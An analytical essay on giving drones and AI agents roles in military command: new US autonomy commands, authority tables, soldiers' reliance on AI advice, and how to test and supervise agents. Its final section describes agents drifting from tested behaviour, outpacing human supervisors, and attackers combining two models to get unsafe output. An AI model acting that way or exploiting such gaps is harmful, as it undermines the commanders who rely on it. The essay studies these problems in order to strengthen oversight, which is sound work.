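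When ordinary units own their drones, the crews train every day with the infantry they support, and the commander does not have to request drones. By late November 2026 the Army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that soldiers launch from aircraft, vehicles or the ground, to 11 divisions and three task forces, an average of just over 100 each, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. But every unit then has to make its equipment work together. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* reports that separate Army offices bought ground robots, aircraft and command software, leaving units with machines that did not share a network or common controls. The Army has since paired development teams with three divisions. One team works on reconnaissance and breaching with the 1st Cavalry Division, and another on resupply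 and casualty evacuation with the 25th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026).

*Infantry Doctrine Proposal* (Naudet, Baird and colleagues, 2025) suggests modelling drone sections on mortar sections. Mortar crews are specialists who train together but belong permanently to an infantry unit, so they know the people they fire for. This arrangement would suit the lieutenant's short-range aircraft but would work less well for long-range drones, because a corps that needed 40 of them in one place would have to collect them from a dozen units reluctant to give them up.

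### Buying drones and commanding them

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026), it will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the power over money, people and equipment that the Army or Navy has. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo requires the team to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

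A day after Hegseth's speech, the Army's acting secretary signed a memo ordering the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and putting one office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The new command is a redesigned Futures and Concepts Command with several research and experimentation organisations added, so it is a modernisation headquarters rather than a fighting force. *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026) describes it as the Army's component of the Pentagon's new command. Although the memo centralises purchasing, it spreads the systems among the Army's ordinary branches by ordering autonomous units inside aviation, armour, artillery, supply, engineer and training formations.

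Accounts differ on what the Pentagon's command needs from Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command, the kind of headquarters that runs American military operations, requires a statute. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says instead that the president can create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the Senate must confirm a four-star commander, and special budget and buying powers may need legislation. This reading is more convincing because it cites the relevant law and a precedent, the return of Space Command in 2019. Under the November memo, if Congress passes nothing, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

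Congress may well pass neither legislation nor funding for the command soon. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar robotics command in June, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, but the House had not adopted it. In early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described its inclusion in the annual defence bill as doubtful. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up money depends on a separate spending bill. By late November that bill had little chance of passing before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. At the start of December 2026, the command had an approved mission, a timetable and two interim leaders, but no commander, legislation or secure funding.

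The plan mostly concerns buying and training.

| Power | Who holds it in December 2026 | What the plan would change |
|---|---|---|
| **Setting priorities for spending** | A Pentagon office for unmanned systems advises on them | The new command takes over |
| **Signing contracts** | Mainly the services | The new command gets buying powers of its own |
| **Training and careers** | The services, which are to create robotics career fields | The new command gets its own staff and career paths |
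| **Ordering missions** | Regional commands, such as Central Command | The new command supports them |

The Pentagon office buys equipment on a large scale without commanding the forces that use it. It says it delivered more than 25,000 drones, boats and counter-drone systems to Central Command in 2026 for about $782 million, according to Soldier Systems' *DRPM-UxS Deliver Over 25,000 Autonomous and Counter-Unmanned Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), but the deliveries gave it no right to choose targets. Southern Command, by contrast, announced in April an autonomous warfare command within its own operational headquarters, although DefenseScoop (2026) found the new command's formal status unclear.

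The national command may also send its own crews into battle, but this is less certain. Its approved mission includes delivering "persistent combat power", but the defence analyst Mick Ryan reads Hegseth's first memo as giving it a supporting role (Ryan, 2026). It could do both by supplying trained drone crews to a regional commander who gives them orders, as Special Operations Command usually does with its troops. But Ukrainian corps commanders already complain about drone regiments that fly over their sectors and take orders from elsewhere. If a crew from the new command flies drones over the lieutenant's brigade, both headquarters need to know beforehand who can order the crew to leave.

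### A written authority table

A table can record such arrangements by listing, for each decision, who holds the authority, under what conditions, who takes over if the holder cannot act, and when the authority expires. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024), Clint Hinote, a retired U.S. Air Force general, offers a rough division of labour to start from, which he presents as hypotheses. People would decide whether to use lethal force, and in what area, for how long and under what rules. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto, and people would decide when to stop early.

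The example below is for a brigade's drone company on one morning, with illustrative figures. It is stricter than Hinote's list because a person must approve each attack on a launcher.

| Decision | Holder | Conditions | Fallback holder | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change course inside the search area** | Drone software | Stays below the height limit | Pilot | End of flight |
| **Follow a vehicle out of the area** | Drone software, subject to the pilot's veto | No artillery fire planned along the route | Nobody, so the drone stays in its area | End of flight |
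| **Attack a launcher in open country** | Platoon leader | Two images less than five minutes old, and no friendly patrol within a kilometre | Platoon sergeant | 12:00 |
| **Attack a launcher within 500 m of houses** | Brigade commander | Advice from a lawyer, and at least ten minutes to decide | Deputy commander at the second command post, then nobody | 12:00 |
| **Shoot down a drone diving at the company** | Gun turret software | The company's own drones are more than 300 m away | Turret gunner | When the company moves |
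| **Use the last ten long-range drones** | Brigade commander | Target is on the priority list | Company commander, for up to three drones | 18:00 |
| **Lend a platoon to a battalion** | Brigade operations officer | The battalion has the platoon's frequencies and flight routes | Company commander | After 24 hours |
| **Widen a drone's limits** | Company commander, up to the brigade's maximum | The drone has passed tests for the wider limits | Nobody | End of flight |
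| **Stop all machine attacks** | Any soldier in the company | None | Not needed | When the company commander lifts the order |

An entry of "nobody" is useful because the lieutenant can see from it that, if both senior officers are out of reach, the brigade would rather lose the launcher beside the village than have her guess. Anyone may stop the machines, but only the company commander may widen their limits, because a needless stop usually means losing a target, while widening the limits needlessly can get people killed. Stopping the gun turret needlessly can also get people killed, so the order to stop should leave it firing at drones that are attacking the company.

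The fallback column can lead to conflicting orders unless the rules define when a holder is out of reach. Suppose the brigade commander's radio fails at 10:00, and at 10:05 the company commander sends three of the ten long-range drones after a fuel convoy. But the brigade commander has found another radio and has just promised all ten to a battalion under attack. A rule that the fallback takes over only after 15 minutes of silence would have prevented this, provided that the first holder also had to announce his return and ask what his stand-in had done.

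An expiry time ends the lieutenant's authority to attack at noon even if jamming blocks the order to stop. If the period is too short, though, she loses her authority whenever the radio fails for long. The commander can grant authority for four hours and reset the four hours every hour while the link works. If the link fails, she has at least three hours left, and he knows that her authority will end within four hours of his last renewal. He should choose the longest period for which he could accept her acting on old instructions.

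No table can list every decision, so it needs a default for unlisted ones, and that default should differ for people and machines. A lieutenant facing an unlisted decision uses her initiative within the commander's intent. A drone takes no new action and reports. Without the default for people, officers may start treating anything missing from the table as forbidden, and wait when they should act. A table of 90 rows would have much the same effect, because nobody would read it under fire.

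### Rules for switching control

Links, threats and politics can change faster than a staff can rewrite the table. NATO's research on command agility gives planners terms for these changes, and its 2010 maturity model describes five approaches to command. Under "conflicted" command, units ignore each other. "De-conflicted" units stay out of one another's way, "coordinated" units link their plans, and "collaborative" units plan together and share resources. At the "edge", units organise themselves around a shared understanding of the task. The Russian 2nd Army's separate drone zones are an example of de-conflicted command, while the 6th Army's overlapping zones require at least coordination. In the model, a mature force can switch between several of these approaches instead of always working at the edge.

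A later NATO group examined the idea using historical cases and simulations and found that no single approach did best in every situation. Many of the simulations used a game in which players or software agents pool clues about a fictional terrorist attack. These simulations are better evidence about sharing information than about changing who may fire while an enemy is attacking.

A brigade could write switching rules like these for its drone company.

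| Trigger | Authority of people | Authority of machines | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Links:** no contact with brigade for 15 minutes | Fallback holders take over | Drones keep searching but take no action that depends on a veto | After 30 minutes of steady contact |
| **Threat:** a mass drone attack on the company | Platoon leaders move their crews without asking | The gun turrets' zone grows from 300 to 600 m, once the company's own drones are clear | After 20 minutes, unless the company commander extends it |
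| **Politics:** ceasefire talks begin | The brigade commander takes back all attacks on launchers | Drones search only, and turrets defend the company | On a written order |

"Tighter" and "looser" are too simple for these changes because people and machines can gain or lose authority separately. When links fail, people gain authority that the brigade delegated in advance, while machines lose some because nobody can veto their actions. Under a mass attack, both people and machines gain authority. A general who orders "decentralised control" without saying whether he means people or machines may find that drones act freely while the officers above them still wait for permission.

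Switching between sets of rules can fail in several ways. If the brigade changes rules as soon as a link drops and changes back as soon as it returns, an intermittent link will leave nobody sure which rules apply. The table therefore requires a longer period of good contact before changing back than of silence before changing over. An enemy who learns the rules may also jam the brigade to make it change them. If ceasefire talks begin during jamming, only the lease will stop the lieutenant's attacks. Units also need to practise changing over, as Miller recommends for Australian soldiers, because a rule first tried in combat may confuse a company more than the jamming does.

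Hinote proposes using software to keep isolated units working together. A commander and his staff would train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations, then load them into subordinate headquarters before fighting starts. When communications links fail, a brigade could consult software that reflects the commander's priorities in more detail than a written order could.

This is attractive for decisions such as which of two bridges to protect. But the software records the general's views from before the battle, and a mistaken view would reach every brigade at once. It could also centralise command while appearing to do the opposite, since a brigade commander who rejected its advice would seem to be rejecting his general. Hinote accepts that algorithms will behave oddly when first used against a real enemy. One might, for example, use up scarce missiles too quickly because it has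 miscalculated their chance of success. He wants trained people in each headquarters who can notice such errors and correct the software while it keeps running.

### Smaller headquarters

Many armies want fewer people in their headquarters. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the U.S. Army to shrink, merge or close headquarters that he considered redundant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals*. The Army then planned to cut 1,000 staff posts from its own headquarters, according to Military Times' *SecDef wields axe to brass, HQs, formations to fashion leaner Army* (2025). Fox News' *Hegseth orders sweeping Army overhaul and consolidation aimed at countering China* reported that the same order called for AI-driven command and control in theatre, corps and division headquarters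 by 2027. The instructions to cut headquarters and to adopt AI were separate, and software could not have filled all the posts. But an army that cuts staff and installs AI at the same time may come to treat the AI as a replacement for the staff.

Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, who with Kwon imagined a soldier briefing a drone swarm, argues for making that replacement deliberately. He says that armies still divide staffs into sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and supply, much as they did in Napoleon's time, and have added people whenever war became more complicated. AI agents could gather reports, compare plans and draft orders, leaving a small team of officers to question the results and decide. In a 2025 CSIS report, he and his co-authors considered how three designs for such a staff would handle three kinds of Chinese attack on Taiwan. They preferred the design in which officers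 and agents keep revising the plan together. They based this preference on reasoning and did not test the designs in a working headquarters.

The military argument for a small headquarters is that it is harder for an enemy to find and destroy, and this holds however good the agents are. Keeping the staff alive is worth accepting a slightly worse plan. Having fewer sections also means fewer handovers at which information can be lost.

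But cutting the staff may remove the people who can tell whether the output is wrong. Suppose a brigade's supply section has three officers on each 12-hour shift, one each for fuel, ammunition and repairs. Agents take over the routine work, and the brigade keeps one officer per shift. If the day officer knows fuel and the night officer knows ammunition, nobody on duty at night can properly check a fuel plan, and nobody on either shift can properly check a repair plan. At the U.S. Army War College, Donovan's plan ignored limits on resources, which is the kind of error a good supply officer is expected to catch.

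The loss also grows over time. Officers learn to judge a fuel plan by writing dozens of bad ones as captains and having someone criticise them. If AI agents write the plans, today's majors can still check them, but the majors of 2040 may never have written one. Jensen's small team of questioners would need that experience, and his small headquarters would give officers fewer chances to get it.

To reduce the danger, a brigade could list the errors that only a post's holder would catch before cutting that post. It could keep some specialists at a safer rear headquarters, though it would lose their help when the links failed. It could also spend one day of each exercise with the agents switched off. Hinote considers a return to human-only command unacceptable in combat because it would slow the unit down, but a headquarters that cannot work without its software has nobody to take over its staff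 work, and hacking or a bad update could stop the whole brigade.

### What two Army trials tested

Placing machines throughout a brigade makes sense only if soldiers can direct large numbers of them. The Army Research Laboratory tested a small part of this ability in a two-week simulation, described by Military Times. Thirteen soldiers operated a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a future military aircraft and a shared supply of launched effects. People controlled the opposing force, so it could adapt, and the soldiers worked under contested conditions.

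The laboratory found that the soldiers adapted quickly and developed effective ways of coordinating. They rated their workload as stable even as the missions became more complex, which is encouraging because supervision time limits how many drones one person can manage. But soldiers can miss things without feeling overloaded, so stable ratings do not show that the group noticed everything it should have. Soldiers in a simulation also face less of the mud, broken parts and fear that wear down a real crew.

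Results for one group of 13 also cannot be scaled up to a brigade, which has several thousand soldiers, by simple multiplication. If a brigade had 30 such groups, there would be 435 pairs (30 × 29 / 2) that might want the same airspace, radio frequency or repair team. The simulation tested none of these pairs, and it had no brigade headquarters moving groups between battalions or deciding which should receive the last drones. Another study from the laboratory, on robots for reconnaissance and screening, listed trust, communications, shared understanding and mental workload as topics that still need research.

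Project Sandhills 2.0, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, used real equipment on one difficult task, breaching defended obstacles. Soldiers planned routes and flew small Bumblebee V2 drones. The project also brought together autonomous trucks, robotic breaching charges, drone swarms, mine detectors and counter-drone tools, including a turret that needed a person's permission to fire. Soldiers and companies collected comments to guide later designs. Sandhills showed that the Army could try many machines on the same problem at once. It did not measure the results against an ordinary breach, and breaching one obstacle on a range leaves out most of what a brigade does afterwards, such as exploiting the gap, supplying the troops beyond it and holding off a counterattack.

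Two retired soldiers, Col. Dave Rowland and Command Sgt. Maj. Brian Hester, argue that autonomy will matter when a brigade has enough machines on enough missions to change how it fights as a whole. They expect soldiers to progress from operating single machines to supervising several, then to coordinating mixed teams, and finally to commanding autonomous formations through mission command. In simulation, the 13 soldiers reached roughly the third stage. After years of war, most of Ukraine's ground robots are still at the first stage or have only limited autonomy. Rowland and Hester want brigades to train with large numbers of machines at their home bases now, so that they find failures before going to the Army's main training centres. A brigade that did this against an opponent free to jam and attack its headquarters would provide the evidence that both trials lack.

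## Training, trust and tolerance of error

A brigade that trains with large numbers of machines will lose some and misuse others. It will learn from this only if its officers report what went wrong, and whether they do depends on how their superiors treated earlier mistakes. A lieutenant who expects a reprimand for every lost drone will fly less boldly and ask permission more often, whatever authority her orders give her.

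### What Swedish officers reported

Nilsson asked Swedish officers about these habits in September and October 2020. He sent 13 multiple-choice questions to the 44 Army students on a higher staff course, and 20 captains and 19 majors replied. They rated ten "enablers" of mission command from 1 to 5, both for importance and for how far each existed where they worked. The ten were the culture of the armed forces, doctrine, the character and competence of both superiors and subordinates, field exercises, unit organisation, working methods and the climate in the unit.

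Average scores for importance ranged from 3.11 to 4.68, and average scores for presence from 2.49 to 3.62. The officers thought doctrine and unit organisation mattered least. Other questions dealt with trust, initiative and failure.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Average agreement, 1–5 |
|---|---|
| I don't mind if subordinates solve a task differently from how I would | 4.24 |
| A commander's personal need for control determines how much room there is for mission command | 4.22 |
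| Training puts established methods ahead of adapting to surprises | 3.84 |
| Looking successful matters more than admitting deficiencies | 3.70 |
| Commanders commonly exercise detailed control | 3.57 |
| Failure harms promotion and access to training | 3.41 |
| Initiative that serves the purpose is welcome even if it departs from the superior's plan | 3.05 |
| My workplace tolerates failure | 2.89 |
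| Postings last long enough to build trust | 2.73 |

The 39 officers said they gave subordinates freedom but that commanders in general did not. They may be unusually tolerant, but people also tend to judge themselves more kindly than they judge their superiors, so an army cannot rely on officers' own accounts to identify micromanagers.

The sample was small, and the Army had already selected these officers for promotion. Nilsson warns that their answers cannot represent the whole force. A score of 2.89 is just below the midpoint, so it suggests mixed experience more than a general fear of failure. The clearest result is that much depends on the individual commander. Company and battalion commanders normally stay two years, so a lieutenant who has earned wide freedom may have to earn it again from a new commander.

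Use of mission command also varied by type of unit. The officers rated ranger units at 4.10, but artillery at only 2.34 and air defence at 2.28. Drone platoons scout like rangers and deliver fire like artillery. If an army places them under the artillery, they may adopt its habits of control as well as its skill in hitting targets.

### Trust in people, reliance on machines

The Forge borrows a definition of trust as a positive expectation of someone and a willingness to be vulnerable to them. Between officers, both are mutual. RUSI's *Trust in AI* describes trust in a machine as expecting certain behaviour from it without assuming that it has intentions or morals. Because the machine takes no risk and makes no promises, "reliance" is a better word for this.

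Trust in a person carries over from one task to another much more than trust in a machine does. A commander who has seen a lieutenant admit a mistake on a supply run has some reason to believe her reports in battle. But if a drone's software correctly identifies 95 of 100 vehicles in open desert and 60 of 100 under trees, the lieutenant should rely on it in the desert and check it in the woods. Matching reliance to actual reliability at the task is called calibrated trust.

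The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 relied too much on their system's incorrect label for the aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS *Vincennes* as an example of the opposite error, because its crew overrode correct information from their ship's system. Training that only taught crews to be suspicious of machines would have helped the Patriot crew but might have made the *Vincennes* crew perform worse.

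An army has to count both kinds of error, accepting false labels and rejecting true ones, and weigh how serious each is. Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles as launchers and is right about 90. One lieutenant accepts every label, so she makes ten wrong decisions. Another rejects nine of the ten false labels but also 30 of the true ones, which makes 31 wrong decisions. The first lieutenant makes fewer mistakes, but if attacking the wrong vehicle is ten times as bad as missing a launcher, her mistakes add up to 100 points and the second lieutenant's to 40.

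### What studies of cadets found

Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, for both errors. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take part, and 236 did. The cadets took the same aircraft-identification test that Horowitz and Kahn had given to civilians in nine countries, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. After answering, they saw advice that was sometimes wrong and could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 of those civilians, all of whom were 25 or under and had attended university.

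In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

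The cadets also considered how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when they read that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. This information made little difference to the civilians.

Cadets were no better than civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate how often people under-used the advice, because the published table seems to include trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Each cadet did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about four of every nine. That comes to about 524 trials across all cadets, and the table covers 516, nearly all of them.

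The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the experiment's findings. Kahn and colleagues did not test cadets before and after a course, and they say they cannot prove that training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. West Point selects its students, and they were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this, but could not adjust for everything that leads people to apply to a military academy. General knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the gap, since it had no significant effect after they adjusted for other factors.

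*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Galliott and Wyatt, reports a 2019 survey of trainee officers' attitudes at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) puts the sample at 800 and reports that "a significant majority" were unwilling to deploy alongside autonomous weapon systems. The respondents were still students, although the article treats them as frontline troops.

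Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) examines American cadets' trust in military AI, both in "centaur" teams, where people direct machines, and in "minotaur" teams, where people carry out an AI's decisions. In a podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko says that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. Showing that training has this effect would require comparing cadets who received it with similar cadets who did not. Henschke adds that trust is useful only if the machine is trustworthy. Sparrow doubts that people who grew up with computers judge them better, since long familiarity can also make people less critical.

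Lushenko has also studied more senior officers, in a survey experiment at American war colleges that described military AI systems and varied nine of their features. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that officers' trust depended on a system's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and how it was regulated. These are sensible considerations, but officers who weigh them in a survey may not do so when they have 30 seconds to decide.

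In 2018 the Australian Army announced a strategy for robots and autonomous systems that depended on teaming soldiers with machines. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, examine what this could mean for command and control. They argue that achieving such teams depends on soldiers' choices as well as on the technology. If soldiers leave a ground robot in its trailer because it once got stuck, its performance in trials makes no difference. The army would need to find out whether the soldiers are under-using a good robot or have correctly judged a bad one, and it could not learn this from a survey of how much they trust robots.

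### Exercises in which things fail

Nilsson's officers complained that exercises were scripted, and they asked for complex, unexpected and overwhelming scenarios. Lt. Col. Patrick McLaughlin, in a 2025 paper summarised by the U.S. Army, wants commanders to inject chaos into training so that different levels of command learn to trust one another. An umpire can do this by cutting the radio links without warning the lieutenant or the brigade commander, because a commander who expects the cut will issue extra instructions beforehand. The umpire then changes the situation, perhaps by putting a friendly patrol near the lieutenant's target. Afterwards, the umpire asks the commander what he would have wanted her to do, and only then tells him what she did. Nilsson's officers and McLaughlin are giving professional advice, and neither source tests whether units trained this way later delegate more.

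Some experimental evidence supports training people with machines that are deliberately made to fail. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. All were warned that the aid could be wrong, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people over-rely more often on an aid that is always highly accurate than on one whose accuracy varies. As machines improve, crews will see fewer real failures, so their training will need to include more artificial ones.

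A drill can teach the lieutenant to ignore reliable software if the training version mislabels one vehicle in five and the real one mislabels one in a hundred. Trainers can plant extra errors to give her practice, but they should show her the real error rate separately and score the correct labels she rejects as well as the wrong ones she accepts. Some planted errors should be missed detections, such as a launcher in plain view with no alert, because the West Point experiment did not test whether people notice what the software misses.

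Nearly everyone recommends education in how AI models fail. *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), from a workshop at NATO's command-and-control centre (C2COE), lists "system literacy" among the essentials. In War on the Rocks, Jensen and Kwon want every soldier to learn the basics of data and how an enemy can manipulate it, and specialists to take deeper courses. The evidence for general courses is weak. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey found the most over-reliance among people who knew a little about AI, and in the 2008 experiment the warning alone was less effective than experience. An hour with 40 photographs that the platoon's own software got wrong would probably teach the lieutenant more than a day of lessons on how neural networks work.

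### Judging the reasoning

Before a mission, a back brief lets the commander check that a subordinate has understood his intent. In *Military Review* in 2000, the American officer Lawrence Shattuck described a study in which company commanders received an order from their own battalion commander and then faced an unexpected change in the situation. Their decisions matched what the battalion commander wanted only about a third of the time. This shows that officers need some such check, but the study did not test whether back briefs help. A subordinate can also repeat an order perfectly without understanding it. The commander learns more by asking, "The bridge is down and you can't reach me. What do you do?" He can test a drone's planning software on similar cases in simulation and observe what it does.

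A review after the mission should judge a lieutenant's decision by what she knew when she made it. People find this difficult. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to students and varied only the outcomes. The students rated the same reasoning as worse when the patient did badly. Reviewers could guard against this bias by grading the lieutenant's reasons before they learn the result. This remedy seems sound, but no army has published a trial of it.

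Better evidence suggests that officers should review successes too. In 2005, Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi compared two groups of Israeli soldiers on navigation exercises. The group that discussed both successes and failures improved more than the group that discussed only failures. The officers in Nilsson's survey scored their workplaces 3.08 for learning from successes and 2.59 for learning from failures.

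Tolerating error is hardest in promotion decisions. If a good lieutenant's attacks succeed 85 per cent of the time, the chance that ten in a row succeed is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 per cent. An army that ends careers after one failure would therefore lose about four out of five of its good lieutenants by their tenth attack, and would keep those who had attacked less often. A poor lieutenant who succeeds 60 per cent of the time has less than a 1 per cent chance of ten straight successes, so results do help distinguish good lieutenants from poor ones, but only over a long run of attacks, which few officers have in combat.

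Promotion boards could read graded records of how an officer reasoned in exercises, including at least one in which the plan was bound to fail. They could also ask how often a commander took decisions back from subordinates without a reason. These proposals rest on argument. Nilsson's officers believed that failure harmed promotion, but he did not check this against promotion records. Commanders may also learn to write whatever the board rewards.

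### Forgiving a machine

Suppose a drone mistakes a farm sprayer with a raised boom for a launcher. A lieutenant looks at two blurred images, follows the rules and approves an attack that kills the farmer. A review finds that most careful officers would have made the same decision. A brigade that tolerates error keeps her in her post and has her show the other platoons what she missed, while still answering for the death.

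If the brigade said the same of the drone, "forgiving" it could only mean keeping it in service, because the drone has no motive to examine and no career to spare. The other 11 aircraft in the platoon run the same software and will probably mislabel the next sprayer. Once the brigade knows this, any later death from the same fault results from somebody's decision to keep flying under the same limits. The tolerance of honest error that covers the lieutenant's first mistake does not cover that decision.

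The machine may not learn from its mistake, so several people have to. The lieutenant learns what a raised boom looks like. The commander can require approval from a higher level near farms until engineers have corrected the software, and other brigades need a warning within hours. The engineers need the images, but they will not get them if the platoon is afraid to send them or a contract restricts access to the footage. Their correction makes the crews' knowledge of the software's weaknesses out of date, and it may introduce new errors. Mark McCallum, in The Forge, suggests that machines might need qualifications and regular retesting, as military aircrew do, particularly if they keep learning in use.

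Aviation also encourages people to report mistakes. American pilots can report an error in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the aviation authority normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. An army could offer the same protection to a lieutenant who reports that she nearly approved a false label, because otherwise the engineers will hear mainly about the errors that killed someone.

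A brigade also has to judge officers who follow bad advice by the same standard as those who reject good advice. Otherwise its officers will have the same reason as Chinese commanders to approve whatever the software recommends. The brigade also should not excuse an expensive system and blame the person who used it. In every case, the reviewer should ask whether the officer had the time and information to judge the advice and made reasonable use of them.

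### When everyone is watching

Most of these tools and Jensen and Kwon's proposed inventory of officers' decisions need records, which drones and headquarters software produce constantly. But Maj. Salvatore Corrado, in a 2025 thesis also summarised by the U.S. Army, argues that constant oversight through live data erodes trust and leaves junior commanders less used to deciding for themselves. Some of Nilsson's officers made a similar complaint about control functions in every part of their work.

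An experiment outside the armed forces supplements Corrado's argument and the Swedish officers' opinion. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein described a Chinese mobile-phone factory where workers hid their own improvements to the process whenever managers could see them. When he hung curtains around some production lines, their output rose by 10 to 15 per cent. Managers could no longer see how the work was done, but they could still check the results because workers recorded their output. Assembling phones is much safer than directing drone strikes, where a soldier's hidden shortcut can kill people, but the experiment shows that close observation can suppress useful initiative.

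The effect of recording probably depends on who sees the record and when. A general who can watch the lieutenant's screen live may be tempted to correct her, whereas reviewing the recording the next day with her company commander helps both of them learn. The brigade could limit live access to decisions that the commander has reserved, such as strikes near the border, and store other recordings for later review. It could also bar promotion boards from using training records that officers did not submit. Investigators would still need full access after a suspected crime, so no commander can honestly promise the lieutenant that nobody will ever look at her recordings.

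Constant observation could also spoil the data that Jensen and Kwon want. A lieutenant who knows that every choice goes on her file will tend to choose what the manual recommends, even when she sees a better option. Software trained on such choices would learn how officers decide when they are protecting themselves, and would recommend the same caution to other lieutenants.

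## Testing, monitoring and withdrawing authority

The brigade's recordings show how the lieutenant and her drones behaved last month. Her commander has to decide whether to let them keep attacking launchers next month, perhaps in a different valley and against an enemy who has studied their attacks. He can rely partly on what he knows of the lieutenant's judgement, but for the software he depends on tests that other people ran, often on an earlier version.

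### What military testers assume

Richard and colleagues examined how much confidence such tests can justify when the software is an AI agent in a headquarters. They screened 26 public documents, mainly on American, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system being tested, and arrived at eight assumptions in four groups.

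Richard and colleagues describe justified confidence as having three parts: a claim, evidence, and an argument connecting them. Engineers call the three together an assurance case. Suppose a brigade's planning agent produced sound supply plans throughout a June trial. The claim is that its plans are safe to use, and the trial is the evidence. The argument is the brigade's reason for expecting the agent to behave in September as it did in June. Richard and colleagues think the argument fails for agents. The Pentagon could therefore keep its promise to test Agent Network rigorously and still not know how the agents will behave in use.

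The table applies the eight assumptions to the planning agent.

| Group | What testers assume | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| **Specifiability** | They can sort possible actions into classes and test a few from each | Combine its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| | They know what information it will receive | Choose its own sources during the task |
| | They know which systems it connects to | Gain a connection to an ally's system after the test |
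| **Stability** | Repeated runs are samples of one stable process | Turn a small early difference into a different plan |
| | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Change its behaviour as its memory fills up |
| | Its goal stays fixed | Reorder its priorities as the battle develops |
| **Composability** | Parts that work alone will work together | Merge a fuel plan and an attack plan that place the same battalion in different towns |
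| **Supervisability** | A person understands it and has time to step in | Make more proposals than an officer can read |

An agent's memory can cause many of these problems. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent keeps a naval task group's picture of the sea up to date from one watch to the next. It passes on sightings and its own guesses without marking which is which, so the relieving officer may mistake a guess about a submarine for a reported sighting. Because nobody has updated the software, normal procedure does not prompt a new test. Clearing the memory would restore the tested version, but it would also remove the continuity that the navy wanted from the agent.

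An agent that chooses its own tools and sources makes test results harder to explain. If testers jam a radar to see how the agent copes, it may consult different sensors, and the testers cannot easily tell whether the jamming or the switch of sensors changed its answer. Delegation adds errors that tests of single agents miss. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output from two models less than 3 per cent of the time when using either alone, and 43 per cent when combining them. The experiment did not involve a military system, so it supports only the general point that models that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination.

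Richard and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in their study. Classified programmes may already do what the public documents omit, and formal documents seldom record the informal skill of experienced testers. They inferred the weaknesses of the tests from the properties of agents, without running an experiment, and most of the literature they used predates the use of agents. They give good reasons to doubt that old test results carry over to agents, but they do not measure how often those results mislead.

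### Claims narrow enough to support

Richard and colleagues think the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for planning". They think testers could support narrower claims as their methods mature, and they propose ten of these.

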